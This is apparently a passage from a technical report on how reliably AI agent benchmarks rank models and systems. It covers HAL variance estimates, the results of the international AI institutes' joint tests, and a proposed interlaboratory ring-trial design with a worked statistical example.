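Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied these formulas to 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The data cover nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. The team estimated the components with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each one. These are the median reliabilities:

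| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
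| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

Every benchmark ranks systems reliably, with reliability values from 0.935 to 0.994. The values for ranking models are lower, from 0.148 on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise the values for models by at most about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline. SciCode's value is probably too high, because every model scored below 10% there and log-odds magnify differences between very low scores.

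Hardy and colleagues also calculated inter-scaffold reliability, the expected correlation between the models' results in two different scaffolds on the same tasks:

(σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA + σ²_res/n_i)

The correlation between models' results under two scaffolds ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If the results are roughly normally distributed, two scaffolds would put about 55% of pairs of models in the same order at the lowest correlation, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, and about 82% at the highest.

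These figures are almost identical to the model reliabilities for the same benchmarks, 0.148 and 0.841. The formulas give nearly equal results when *n_a* is 1, so the model reliabilities in the table appear to apply to rankings made with a single scaffold. Averaging over two scaffolds would raise the reliability from 0.148 to about 0.26 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.543 to about 0.70 for SWE-bench Verified Mini.

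The team then analysed all nine benchmarks together. Scores varied about as much between models as between scaffolds, with standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.79 in log-odds, although the 95% interval for scaffolds ran from 0.06 to 1.74. Part of the model–scaffold interaction was the same on every benchmark (0.36) and part was specific to each benchmark (0.55). This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the best scaffold for four of their five models changed between benchmarks.

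Because so much of the variation is specific to a benchmark, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running everything in HAL cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of about 0.71. The gain applies only to rankings of general ability across different kinds of task, so a laboratory interested only in software engineering would not benefit from adding customer service tasks.

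As a check, Hardy and colleagues analysed the Harbor Index, which has 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks and results for nine models and four scaffolds. They found the same benefit from breadth across the 13 benchmarks that had at least three tasks. The result is fragile, because reliability fell when they kept only benchmarks with four or more tasks.

A benchmark can rank models reliably even when the scores themselves are unreliable. A shift shared by all models leaves the ranking unchanged but can push one of them over a regulatory threshold. When scores are compared with a threshold, the scaffold's general effect and the difficulty of the tasks therefore count as error, although they do not for a ranking. Calculated this way, reliability was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. Laboratories that share a task list avoid the error due to task difficulty, but not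 the error due to scaffolds.

### How far the estimates apply to laboratories

With only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, the data contain little information about how scaffolds vary. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. On USACO, a set of programming competition problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so the estimate of the model–scaffold interaction depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark each. The results also depend on which models were compared, because similar models have a small σ²_M and any test will rank them less reliably.

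HAL ran its evaluations through one shared harness, so its data show how results change with the scaffold, but not how they change when another laboratory runs the same scaffold with its own sandboxes, provider and grader. None of the reliabilities above includes between-laboratory variance. HAL also rarely repeated an attempt with the same task, model and scaffold, so σ²_res mixes run-to-run noise with three-way interactions.

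Running every model in every scaffold several times separates the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. *When Agents Fail* (2026) describes such a design, with four models, four scaffolds and four attempts at every task on four benchmarks, and three models on two more benchmarks. Separating a laboratory's own effect from that of the scaffold it prefers would also require several laboratories to run the same models in the same scaffolds.

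## Learning from comparisons already made between laboratories

Government AI institutes have come close to running a comparison that can isolate a laboratory's own effect on an agent score. Their network first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and the South Korean and Singaporean institutes then ran another between themselves.

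### The first two joint tests

In the pilot test of November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. The tasks needed no tools, but the results show how laboratories come to disagree and what it takes to find out why. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* lists scores by institute for two benchmarks. The last column adds the standard deviation between the three institutes, in points:

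| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores still differed by up to 6.5 points. They then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had extracted the final answer differently and allowed different numbers of tokens for reasoning. Correcting this raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, and the remaining standard deviation was 0.9. Independent laboratories would probably agree less closely, because these teams were looking for the cause of a gap they already knew about. They had less reason to look for errors that happened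 to leave their scores equal.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time optimizing its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. The 4.7-point spread is therefore the spread when each laboratory uses its own method.

The second joint test, in February 2025, included agents, but only one laboratory, the UK institute, ran them. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges, with ten attempts per task (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The institutes had agreed on the prompts beforehand, so they avoided much of the reconciling they had done in the pilot.

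The rest of the test covered safety in conversation. Singapore ran the prompts in ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese parts to see whether the inference environment mattered. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) bases its main results on a single run per language, so they contain no estimate of variation between laboratories.

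### The joint test of agents

The third joint test, in July 2025, was devoted to agents and had two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

In the cybersecurity part, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. The tasks came from Cybench and from Intercode, a set of 79 easier challenges. The institutes agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and a Python tool. They also used common code to translate each model's messages and tool calls into the format of their evaluation software, Inspect. Each institute then varied different settings, changing one at a time:

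| Setting | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; no clear effect on Model F |
| Prompt | Two versions with added guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no command-line tools | No significant effect |
| Token limit | 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Attempts per task | Up to ten | Little gain in certainty after five |

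The estimates for temperature, prompts and tools come from HiBayES, UK AISI's statistical framework. It fitted a single hierarchical beta-binomial model to all the results, with tasks grouped by benchmark and allowed to differ in difficulty. The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any setting did. In the prompt comparison, for example, Model E with the standard prompt solved 67.5% of Intercode but only 10.5% of Cybench.

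HiBayES found no significant effect of the new prompts across both benchmarks and models, but two laboratories using these prompts could well differ by 5 points on Intercode. On that benchmark, one new prompt lowered Model E's score from 67.5% to 62.0%, and the other lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. With ten attempts at the same 79 tasks, variation between attempts gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. Both drops are more than twice that, but they are the largest of eight comparisons, so chance may account for some of their size.

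Agents could still use Python and the command line after the corresponding tool was removed, because both remained installed in the sandbox. An agent without the Python tool could start Python from the command line, and an agent without the command-line tool could run shell commands from Python. The agents often found these workarounds, but using them took more tokens. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A laboratory with a much tighter token limit would probably have seen a larger drop in scores.

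Seah and colleagues saw the uncertainty level off after five attempts, as expected if their intervals also include differences between tasks. But for laboratories that share a task list, going from five attempts to ten still removes 29% of the noise in each mean. Five attempts may therefore be enough to describe a model but too few to detect a small gap between laboratories. Single attempts were unreliable, since 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks had mixed results across attempts for Model E, and 45 did for Model F.

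### Temperature and faulty environments

In their analysis, Seah and colleagues identify Model E as sensitive to temperature, but their list of key findings has Model F instead. Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% (in relative terms) between temperatures 0.55 and 1.15. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, also gives Model F. The HiBayES estimates and the separate analysis of the Intercode logs both point to Model E, so Seah and colleagues most likely swapped the names in the list.

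The difference may come from the sampling settings rather than the models. For Model F, the software considered only the 64 most likely tokens at each step, and among those only the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had neither limit, so a high temperature could make it pick very unlikely tokens. Two laboratories that both report "temperature 1.0" could therefore be sampling quite differently.

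The institutes recommend a quick sweep on a few tasks to find the best settings for each model before a full evaluation. This suits a laboratory that wants to know what a model can do. In a comparison between laboratories, separate sweeps on a few noisy tasks could lead each laboratory to a different temperature, so a coordinator would need to run the sweep once and share the result.

The logs also contained signs of faulty environments. A search of the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Internal Server Error" found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These percentages don't measure how often the sandbox failed, because an agent can encounter an error and then fail for another reason, and an agent that tries more things may encounter more errors.

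Seah and colleagues checked some cases by hand. In one task, which both models failed on all ten attempts, the sandbox could not resolve the address of a file that opened in a web browser. That task is worth 1.3 points on Intercode, so a laboratory whose sandbox could reach the file might score that much higher with the same agent. In another task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". All laboratories that used the prompt would share this fault, so comparing their scores would not reveal it.

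### The missing scores by laboratory

The cybersecurity part could have produced the first estimate of between-laboratory variance for agents, because three institutes had agreed on models, tasks, limits and a baseline with ten attempts per task. But Seah and colleagues publish the results by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute. The cybersecurity appendix adds further analysis of the transcripts and a grid of each model's passes and failures on Intercode, but it also does not show which institute ran what.

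The HiBayES model has no term for the institute either. Different institutes varied different settings, so an institute's effect on the scores could be confused with the effect of the setting it tested. If all three ran the full baseline, publishing each institute's baseline scores separately would be enough for a first, rough estimate of σ_L.

The part on fraud and leaks gives some idea of how much human graders disagree. Singapore ran the main tests, running each of 156 tasks per language once, and institutes then marked the agents' actions by hand. Several institutes reported English pass rates for what appear to be the same outputs. For the closed model, Model A, Canada reported an overall rate of 57.1%, Korea 59.5% and France 60%.

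Agreement was worse on a set of 25 harmless tasks that an agent could still handle unsafely. Japan reports that the open model, Model B, passed seven of them (28%), while Australia reports three (12%). Australia attributes most of the failures to tool calls that broke off or never finished. Seah and colleagues note that some annotators readily marked such unclear cases as not assessable while others chose pass or fail, which may explain part of the gap.

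### Korea and Singapore test the same agents

The joint test by Korea and Singapore does give separate results for each institute. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios, such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund, in which an agent must complete its work without leaking sensitive data. Each institute ran three models ten times on every scenario, for 660 attempts in total. The scenarios had specific conditions for correctness and safety, and a fourth model judged whether the agent met them.

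The institutes standardized the core design of the tasks and the main test parameters, but each ran the agents in its own environment. Servers, prompts, the software around the model and the handling of conversation turns all differed to some extent. So did the results:

| Model | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea | Correctness conditions met, Singapore | Correctness conditions met, Korea |
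|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 39.4% | 8.2% | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| B (large, open) | 13.6% | 2.9% | 68.3% | 58.5% |
| C (small, open) | 2.1% | 0% | 33.5% | 7.1% |

Variation between attempts cannot explain the 31-point gap for Model A, because with about 110 attempts on each side it gives the difference a standard deviation of at most 5.3 points. For Model B, the 11-point gap is about three times its standard deviation. For Model C, both scores are so close to zero that the 2-point gap could easily be chance.

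The results for Model A allow a crude estimate of σ_L. With two laboratories, the standard deviation between their means is the gap divided by √2, which gives 22 points here. Subtracting the noise between attempts barely changes this estimate. But two laboratories provide very little evidence about laboratories in general. If laboratory effects are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 10 points and has no useful upper limit. The estimate also includes the effect of each institute's scaffold, so it measures how well laboratories agree when they share tasks and build the rest themselves.

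Much of the gap comes from the scoring rule. Model A met 85.1% of the correctness conditions in Singapore's results and 73.2% in Korea's, a gap of 12 points. The gap in fully correct attempts was 25 points, with 58.7% in Singapore's results and 33.6% in Korea's. An attempt had 5.4 correctness conditions on average. If an agent met each condition independently, the per-condition rates would imply that 42% and 19% of attempts were fully correct, a gap of 23 points. Requiring every condition to hold can therefore roughly double a disagreement, and readers can see this effect when laboratories publish both kinds of score.

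Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, with Model A first and Model C last. The gap in points between the institutes differed greatly from model to model, but the shift in log-odds was similar for the two stronger models, at 2.0 for Model A and 1.7 for Model B. This is consistent with Korea's setup making the scenarios harder for both models to about the same degree, but the evidence is weak because Korea's figure for Model B rests on three successes.

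Similar scores from two laboratories can also mislead when they are based on very different amounts of evidence. Model C met 63.5% of the applicable safety conditions in Singapore and 59.6% in Korea. A safety condition applies only if the agent reaches the step where it could leak something. In Korea, 82% of Model C's safety conditions never applied, compared with 26% in Singapore, so the Korean figure is based on 47 judgements and the Singaporean one on 293. The institutes also excluded attempts that hit the turn limit, which removed 41 of Model C's 110 attempts in Korea and 13 in Singapore.

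Singapore AISI attributes the gaps in scores to differences in setup and scaffolding. The judge is a less likely cause, because people who checked a tenth of the attempts disagreed with it at almost the same rate at both institutes (6% and 7% for correctness, and 18% at each for safety). But each institute ran only its own setup, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from the prompts, the turn limits or the simulated tools.

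This joint test comes closest of the four to a ring trial of agents, because both laboratories repeated the same tasks and published separate scores. None of the four is a full ring trial, which would require more laboratories and, under ISO 5725, the same method in each.

### Scores that several organizations reported for one model

Published scores also allow comparisons, since different organizations sometimes test the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, some of them agent benchmarks. Only about 900 combinations of model and benchmark, or 1.8%, had results from more than one party.

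Reuel and colleagues set a threshold of 5% for differences between those organizations' scores. Scores differed by more than that in 7.2% of the combinations with several reporting parties. When the researchers restricted the comparison to 181 groups in which several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 of them (52%) exceeded the threshold.

Neither percentage estimates between-laboratory variance. The threshold is not adjusted for noise, and differences between repeated runs in one laboratory can exceed it too. If σ_r is 3 points, as in the earlier invented list of 100 tasks, two single runs differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time. The models and benchmarks that several organizations chose to test are also unlikely to be typical.

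The published records rarely contain enough detail to find the cause of a disagreement. For 180 combinations, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the model's developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the token limit, and the developers filled in none. For agent benchmarks, every result lacked the fields that describe the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

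Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which has no agent tasks. They found that the "contributor", meaning whoever submitted the model, accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did. They link this effect to differences in training data, computing power and tuning. Because the figure reflects who made or adapted a model, a coordinator should not mistake it for a laboratory effect or use it as a value for σ_L.

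Repeating someone else's agent evaluation is more informative when the two sides can compare their setups. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with outside evaluators' tests. Anthropic traced its mismatch with the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard to memory limits, and OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score to the scaffold's handling of context. Both cases became known because the developer was dissatisfied with the original result. Reruns that confirm a score attract less attention, so a collection of cases like these two would overstate how far laboratories usually differ.

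## Planning a ring trial of agent evaluations

Laboratories agree to join a ring trial before anyone knows whether the scores will match, so the results do not depend on who was unhappy with a score. Much of the procedure can follow established practice in chemistry and engineering, but the circulated items, the comparison of several setups and the rules for failed attempts need adapting for agents.

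### Purpose and roles

The coordinator first writes down what the trial should estimate, including whether the score describes a model or a system. ISO's standard design gives overall responsibility to a panel of people who know the method, at least one of whom has experience in statistics. An executive officer at one laboratory recruits the other laboratories, sends out the items and answers questions. Each participating laboratory names a supervisor, who reports the results but does not run the tests, and an operator, who runs them.

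The operator should be someone who normally does this work and should receive only the written method, because the trial is meant to measure how precise the method is in routine use. If a laboratory instead gave the job to its best engineer for a month, the trial would underestimate how much routine scores differ. A log of staff hours and code changes would show the extra effort.

### What the laboratories receive

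Chemists circulate portions of one well-mixed sample. An agent trial can circulate four kinds of item, which expose different sources of disagreement:

| Item | How the coordinator fixes it | Possible sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Checksum of the weights; named inference engine, number format and sampling settings | Hardware, sandbox, grader and any scaffold the laboratory chooses |
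| API model | Dated version name, one provider, a set period for testing | The same, plus the provider's service |
| Scripted agent | Checksum of the program | Sandbox, harness and grader |
| Stored attempts | Checksum of the transcripts and final files | Grader |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. If two laboratories compute the same checksum, they almost certainly have identical model files. They can still run those files differently, so the coordinator also has to specify the inference engine and its settings. Running a few hundred single-reply questions with a known reference score would reveal a badly configured copy of the model.

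The scripted agent is a program that runs fixed commands on each task, without a language model. It extends the reference solutions that many benchmarks include. If its scripts solve 60 of 100 tasks and fail the other 40 in planned ways, such as leaving a fault unrepaired, every laboratory should report the same 60 passes. The planned failures are needed to detect a grader that accepts everything.

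The scripts should also use about as much memory and time as a real agent. If they use far less, a sandbox with a tight memory limit will pass the check and then shut down real agents. When this happens, laboratories agree on the scripted agent but have very different numbers of crashes in the real runs.

To test grading alone, the laboratories can all grade the same set of stored attempts. A transcript is enough if a language model judges the conversation, but test scripts need the files that the agent left behind. Each laboratory should grade the set twice. If its two gradings differ, the grader is noisy. If two laboratories differ in the same way both times, they are probably using different versions or settings of the grader.

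### Whether the items are identical and stable

*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) gives numerical rules that a ring trial can borrow. The coordinator picks at least ten packaged samples at random and measures each twice. The standard deviation between samples must be no more than 0.3 times the standard deviation that the test allows between laboratories. The protocol gives one tenth of that allowed standard deviation as an example of a tolerable shift over time.

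In an acoustics trial, 14 laboratories used their own methods to measure the stiffness of slabs of five porous materials, and their results agreed poorly (Bonfiglio, Pompoli and colleagues, 2018, *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties*). The organizers had not checked beforehand that the slabs were uniform, and they describe one material as highly inhomogeneous, so some of the disagreement may have come from the slabs.

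Laboratories can compare checksums to confirm that they have identical weights, scripts and stored attempts. A model served through an API has no checksum that outsiders can verify, and the service may differ between laboratories or change during the trial under the same version name.

Repeated runs cannot rule out small differences of this kind. If the coordinator wants to detect a between-laboratory standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 0.3 rule allows the model itself to vary by 0.45 points. Detecting a difference of 0.45 points takes about 175 runs on each side if σ_r is also 1.5 points. A coordinator can realistically find only large faults, and one inexpensive way to find them is to send the same single-reply questions from every laboratory's account on the same day and compare accuracy, length and refusals.

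Eurachem's *Let’s call a PT scheme a PT scheme!* (2026) distinguishes sequential schemes, in which one item travels from laboratory to laboratory, from simultaneous schemes, in which all participants receive similar items at once. Laboratories should test an API model simultaneously, within a week or two. In a sequential scheme, the model might change before the last laboratory tests it, and any resulting change in score would look like a difference between laboratories.

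The coordinator can detect changes during the trial with a method from lipidomics, the large-scale measurement of fats in biological samples. *Clinical lipidomics* describes how laboratories remeasure a control sample at regular intervals throughout a long series of measurements. For an API model, the coordinator could run the same evaluation once a day. If σ_r is 1.5 points, comparing the seven runs from one week with the seven from another has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 2.2 points.

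A shift in the control runs may come from a change in the model or in the coordinator's own setup. To tell these apart, Thompson and colleagues recommend measuring exposed samples together with samples kept under stable conditions. Nobody outside the provider can store an old copy of an API model, but the coordinator can run an open-weight model in the same sandbox on the same days. If only the API model's score moves, the change is probably on the provider's side. If both scores move, the sandbox or grader has probably changed.

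### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should be private, so that neither agents nor participants can look up the answers. Sending them to an API model reveals them to its provider, so the coordinator needs an agreement that the provider will not keep or train on them. If the provider breaks the agreement, a later version of the model may improve more on these tasks than on new ones of the same kind. The tasks should also be stable, with all packages and data inside the sandbox image and no dependence on the live web.

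Tasks that a model always passes or always fails are little help in detecting small differences between laboratories. Suppose one laboratory's setup slightly changes the odds of success, by the same factor on every task. The score shifts in proportion to the average of p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the chance of passing task i, but the noise grows only with the square root of that average. The average was 0.09 in the earlier invented list of 100 tasks, and it would be 0.25 if every task had a 50% chance of success. The ratio of shift to noise would then be 1.7 times as high. Achieving the same ratio with the original tasks would take 2.8 times as many runs.

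This selection also makes the laboratories look further apart. The same change in odds moves the score 2.8 times as many points on the selected list as on the original one, so the resulting σ_L does not apply to the full benchmark. The coordinator should publish the pass rates along with σ_L. A pass rate estimated from only a few attempts can also make a task look suitable when the model almost always passes it.

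### Three arms

To find out how much the choice of scaffold adds to the spread, an agent trial can go beyond ISO's single-method design and have the same laboratories test the same model in three arms:

| Arm | Shared by all laboratories | Chosen or supplied by each laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Locked package | Model, tasks, scaffold, sandbox images, limits, grader | Machines, network, staff |
| Own scaffold | Model, tasks, sandbox images, limits, grader | Machines, network, staff, usual scaffold |
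| Free elicitation | Model, tasks, grader | Everything else, including limits, sampling settings and tuning for the model |

Suppose the between-laboratory standard deviation is 1.5 points with the locked package and 4.5 with each laboratory's own scaffold. If the scaffold's effect is independent of the other differences between laboratories, the variances add, and the choice of scaffold contributes

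√(4.5² − 1.5²) = √18 ≈ 4.2 points

This is a rough estimate, because with ten laboratories the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 8 points.

The coordinator can test the assumption of independence by subtracting each laboratory's locked score from its score with its own scaffold, which cancels effects that are the same in both arms. After removing run-to-run noise, the standard deviation of these differences should also be about 4.2. A clearly different value suggests that the effects are related, for instance because slow machines lower scores more with elaborate scaffolds than with simple ones.

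If free elicitation increases the spread, the same subtraction gives its contribution, which is about 4.0 points for a rise from 4.5 to 6. Tuning may instead shrink the spread by bringing weak setups up to the level of strong ones. The coordinator should also report the change in the mean score, since a higher mean with a smaller spread would suggest that the laboratories' usual scaffolds had been limiting the model's performance.

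Lipidomics offers a precedent for the arm in which each laboratory uses its own scaffold. In 2017, Bowden and colleagues reported how 31 laboratories used their own methods, instruments and software to analyse SRM 1950, a reference plasma that the US standards agency NIST had prepared from the blood of 100 people. According to *Expanding Lipidomic Coverage in Multisegment Injection–Nonaqueous Capillary Electrophoresis–Mass Spectrometry*, the laboratories measured 1,527 different lipids, but at least five laboratories reported results that agreed closely enough for only 339 of these lipids.

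The comparison still produced reference values, which *MS-based lipidomics of human blood plasma* recommends for harmonizing later data. Results were comparable only where several laboratories measured the same thing, so an agent trial should fix the task list. Because every laboratory in the comparison used its own workflow, the overall spread could not show how much of the disagreement came from the workflows.

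*Achieving Absolute Molar Lipid Concentrations* mentions another ring trial, which used a single commercial kit, similar to a locked package, and produced consensus values for 250 metabolites. The three arms include both designs with the same laboratories and items, so one spread can be subtracted from the other.

In the first arm, participants may edit the locked package to make it run, for example by raising a time limit, so the software should write its own checksum into every log. They may also handle an unfamiliar package badly, a limitation that Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2026) notes for studies with one prescribed procedure. Practice tasks outside the trial help with this. In the second arm, several laboratories may use the same open-source scaffold, which would make their scores cluster and the spread small.

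In the free arm, laboratories may tune their setups on the scored tasks. To prevent this, each laboratory should submit a checksum of its scaffold and settings for both later arms before it receives the tasks. The coordinator can also hold back some tasks and test the tuned setups on them. If the gains from tuning disappear on these tasks, the laboratory has probably fitted its setup to the scored ones. Running the arms in a random order within the same period keeps changes in the model from being mistaken for differences between arms.

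### The pilot round

CIPAC, which organizes collaborative studies of pesticide analysis methods, schedules a pilot trial before laboratories are recruited. *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies* (Horwitz, 1995) also requires thorough testing within one laboratory first, including on different days. If one laboratory's results vary too much from day to day, results from different laboratories are unlikely to agree any better.

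Horwitz also mentions ruggedness trials, which vary the conditions to find out how tightly a method must control them. Anthropic's test of six resource settings on Terminal-Bench was in effect a ruggedness trial for memory. An agent trial could also vary time limits and provider speed, and the locked package would then hold constant any condition that affects the score.

Two or three laboratories could then pilot the package with the scripted agent, the stored attempts and a small set of tasks. They should compare logs and fix faults, as the government institutes did with GSM8K. The pilot also provides a first estimate of σ_r and of the cost per attempt.

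At least one pilot laboratory should have had no part in building the package. If only the package's developers take part, the pilot misses unwritten steps because they already know how to work around the package's faults. Many questions from laboratories at the start of the full trial are a sign that this has happened.

### How many laboratories, models and runs

Horwitz requires at least eight laboratories, or five if the method needs very expensive equipment or specialized laboratories. ISO prescribes no number in its annex on the subject but gives a formula for the precision that a trial can expect. If σ_R is twice σ_r and each laboratory does three runs, the estimate of σ_R should fall within these margins of the true value 95% of the time:

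| Laboratories | Margin |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±58% |
| 8 | ±44% |
| 10 | ±39% |
| 15 | ±31% |
| 20 | ±27% |

Eight to 15 laboratories is therefore a sensible range for agents. Fewer than eight give a very rough estimate, and going from 15 to 20 narrows the margin by only four percentage points. If a coordinator cannot find eight, ISO 5725-3 (ISO, 2023) describes designs that require fewer.

One organization can count as several laboratories under ISO's definition if it has separate operators with independent equipment. Two teams at one company might qualify, but they may share code and habits. If their scores are much closer to each other than to the other laboratories' scores, the trial has fewer independent laboratories than planned.

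Horwitz also asks for at least five materials, since precision can depend on what the laboratories measure. For agents, the nearest equivalent of a material is one model on one task list. Korea's and Singapore's scores differed far more for the strongest model than for the weakest, so one model would not have been representative. Three models of different strength would be reasonable for a first trial, though this is fewer than chemists require.

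The number of runs depends mainly on the locked arm, where the differences should be smallest. With ten laboratories and a σ_r of 3 points, as in the invented list of 100 tasks, five runs per laboratory give about a 50% chance of detecting a σ_L of 1.5 points. Ten runs per laboratory raise that chance to about 80%. If σ_r is 1.5 points, as is typical with 500 tasks, the chance is about 95% with five runs per laboratory.

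The runs also have to be independent. ISO warns that an operator who remembers one result may let it influence the next. With agents, the usual causes of dependence would be a cache that returns old replies or a sandbox that still contains files from the previous run. Long transcripts that match word for word suggest caching, and a task that is already partly done when the agent starts suggests leftover files.

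### Submission, logs and failed runs

Laboratories should submit their results by a fixed deadline, and the coordinator should open them all together. This prevents participants from searching for errors only when their scores are far from the others. Thompson and colleagues reject late results and allow no corrections in proficiency tests, because these tests also cover the reporting of results. In a ring trial, a typing error gives little information about the method, and Horwitz prefers asking a laboratory about a suspicious value to removing it with a statistical test. The coordinator can therefore accept documented corrections but should keep the original submission. If nearly all corrections move scores towards the average, the participants have probably seen one another's results.

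ISO 5725 covers only results on a continuous scale, so the result for each run is its percentage score. Laboratories should also submit the pass or fail result for every task and the full logs, without which the organisers can measure a disagreement between laboratories but seldom explain it. For agents, the logs include every model request, reply and tool call, with times, software versions, memory use and the reason each attempt ended.

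The rules for failed runs need the most care. In chemistry, Horwitz excludes data affected by equipment faults, but a sandbox running out of memory may be one of the differences between laboratories that the trial should measure. One workable rule is to repeat an attempt if the provider was unavailable before the agent's first action, and to count later crashes and timeouts as failures. The coordinator should also publish the scores without those crashes to show how much the rule affects them.

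A laboratory that repeats only its failures will report too high a score. The organiser can detect this by checking the logs for extra, unreported attempts, mostly on tasks that the laboratory first failed. If a laboratory submits more complete runs than planned and all are valid, ISO allows the organiser to select the planned number at random. ISO also advises operators to report a mistake instead of adjusting the result, because one or two missing results do not spoil a trial.

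### Confidentiality and cost

Thompson and colleagues recommend identifying participants only by random codes that change each round. The acoustics trial published a list of its participants but reported their results under random numbers. Codes offer less protection in an agent trial, because a prompt or tool name in the logs can reveal who built the scaffold. The coordinator should keep the raw logs private, at least while the tasks are in use, and check that published extracts contain no such clues.

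The computing cost depends mostly on the number of attempts. With ten laboratories, 100 tasks, three models and ten runs in each of the three arms, a trial would need 90,000 attempts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $1.84 per attempt, and at that rate this design would cost roughly $166,000. Restricting the second and third arms to one model and five runs would reduce the total to 40,000 attempts and about $74,000. Staff time, pilot runs and tuning are extra, and long tasks or expensive models could raise the price per attempt considerably.

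If the pilot shows that the budget is too small, the coordinator can drop the free arm first, because the other two arms are enough to estimate the effect of the scaffold. Cutting laboratories instead would save as much money but make every estimate of σ_L less certain.

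## Computing precision from pass and fail results

The coordinator arranges the submitted scores in a table for each model in each arm, with a row for each laboratory and a column for each run. In the ISO 5725 model, every score is the sum of a general mean, a laboratory effect and a run error: Y_ij = μ + L_i + E_ij. The coordinator cannot determine the laboratory effect or the run error from a single score, but can use repeated runs in several laboratories to estimate how much each varies.

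### A worked example with six laboratories

In this invented example, six laboratories each run the same model five times on the same 100 tasks:

| Laboratory | Scores of the five runs (%) | Mean | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61, 58, 64, 60, 62 | 61.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 66, 63, 60, 67, 65 | 64.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 57, 62, 59, 55, 60 | 58.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 68, 62, 66, 70, 64 | 66.0 | 3.2 |
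| 5 | 62, 59, 66, 61, 64 | 62.4 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 54, 47, 58, 51, 54 | 52.8 | 4.1 |

The calculation has four steps. Following ISO, *s* stands for an estimate of the true value σ.

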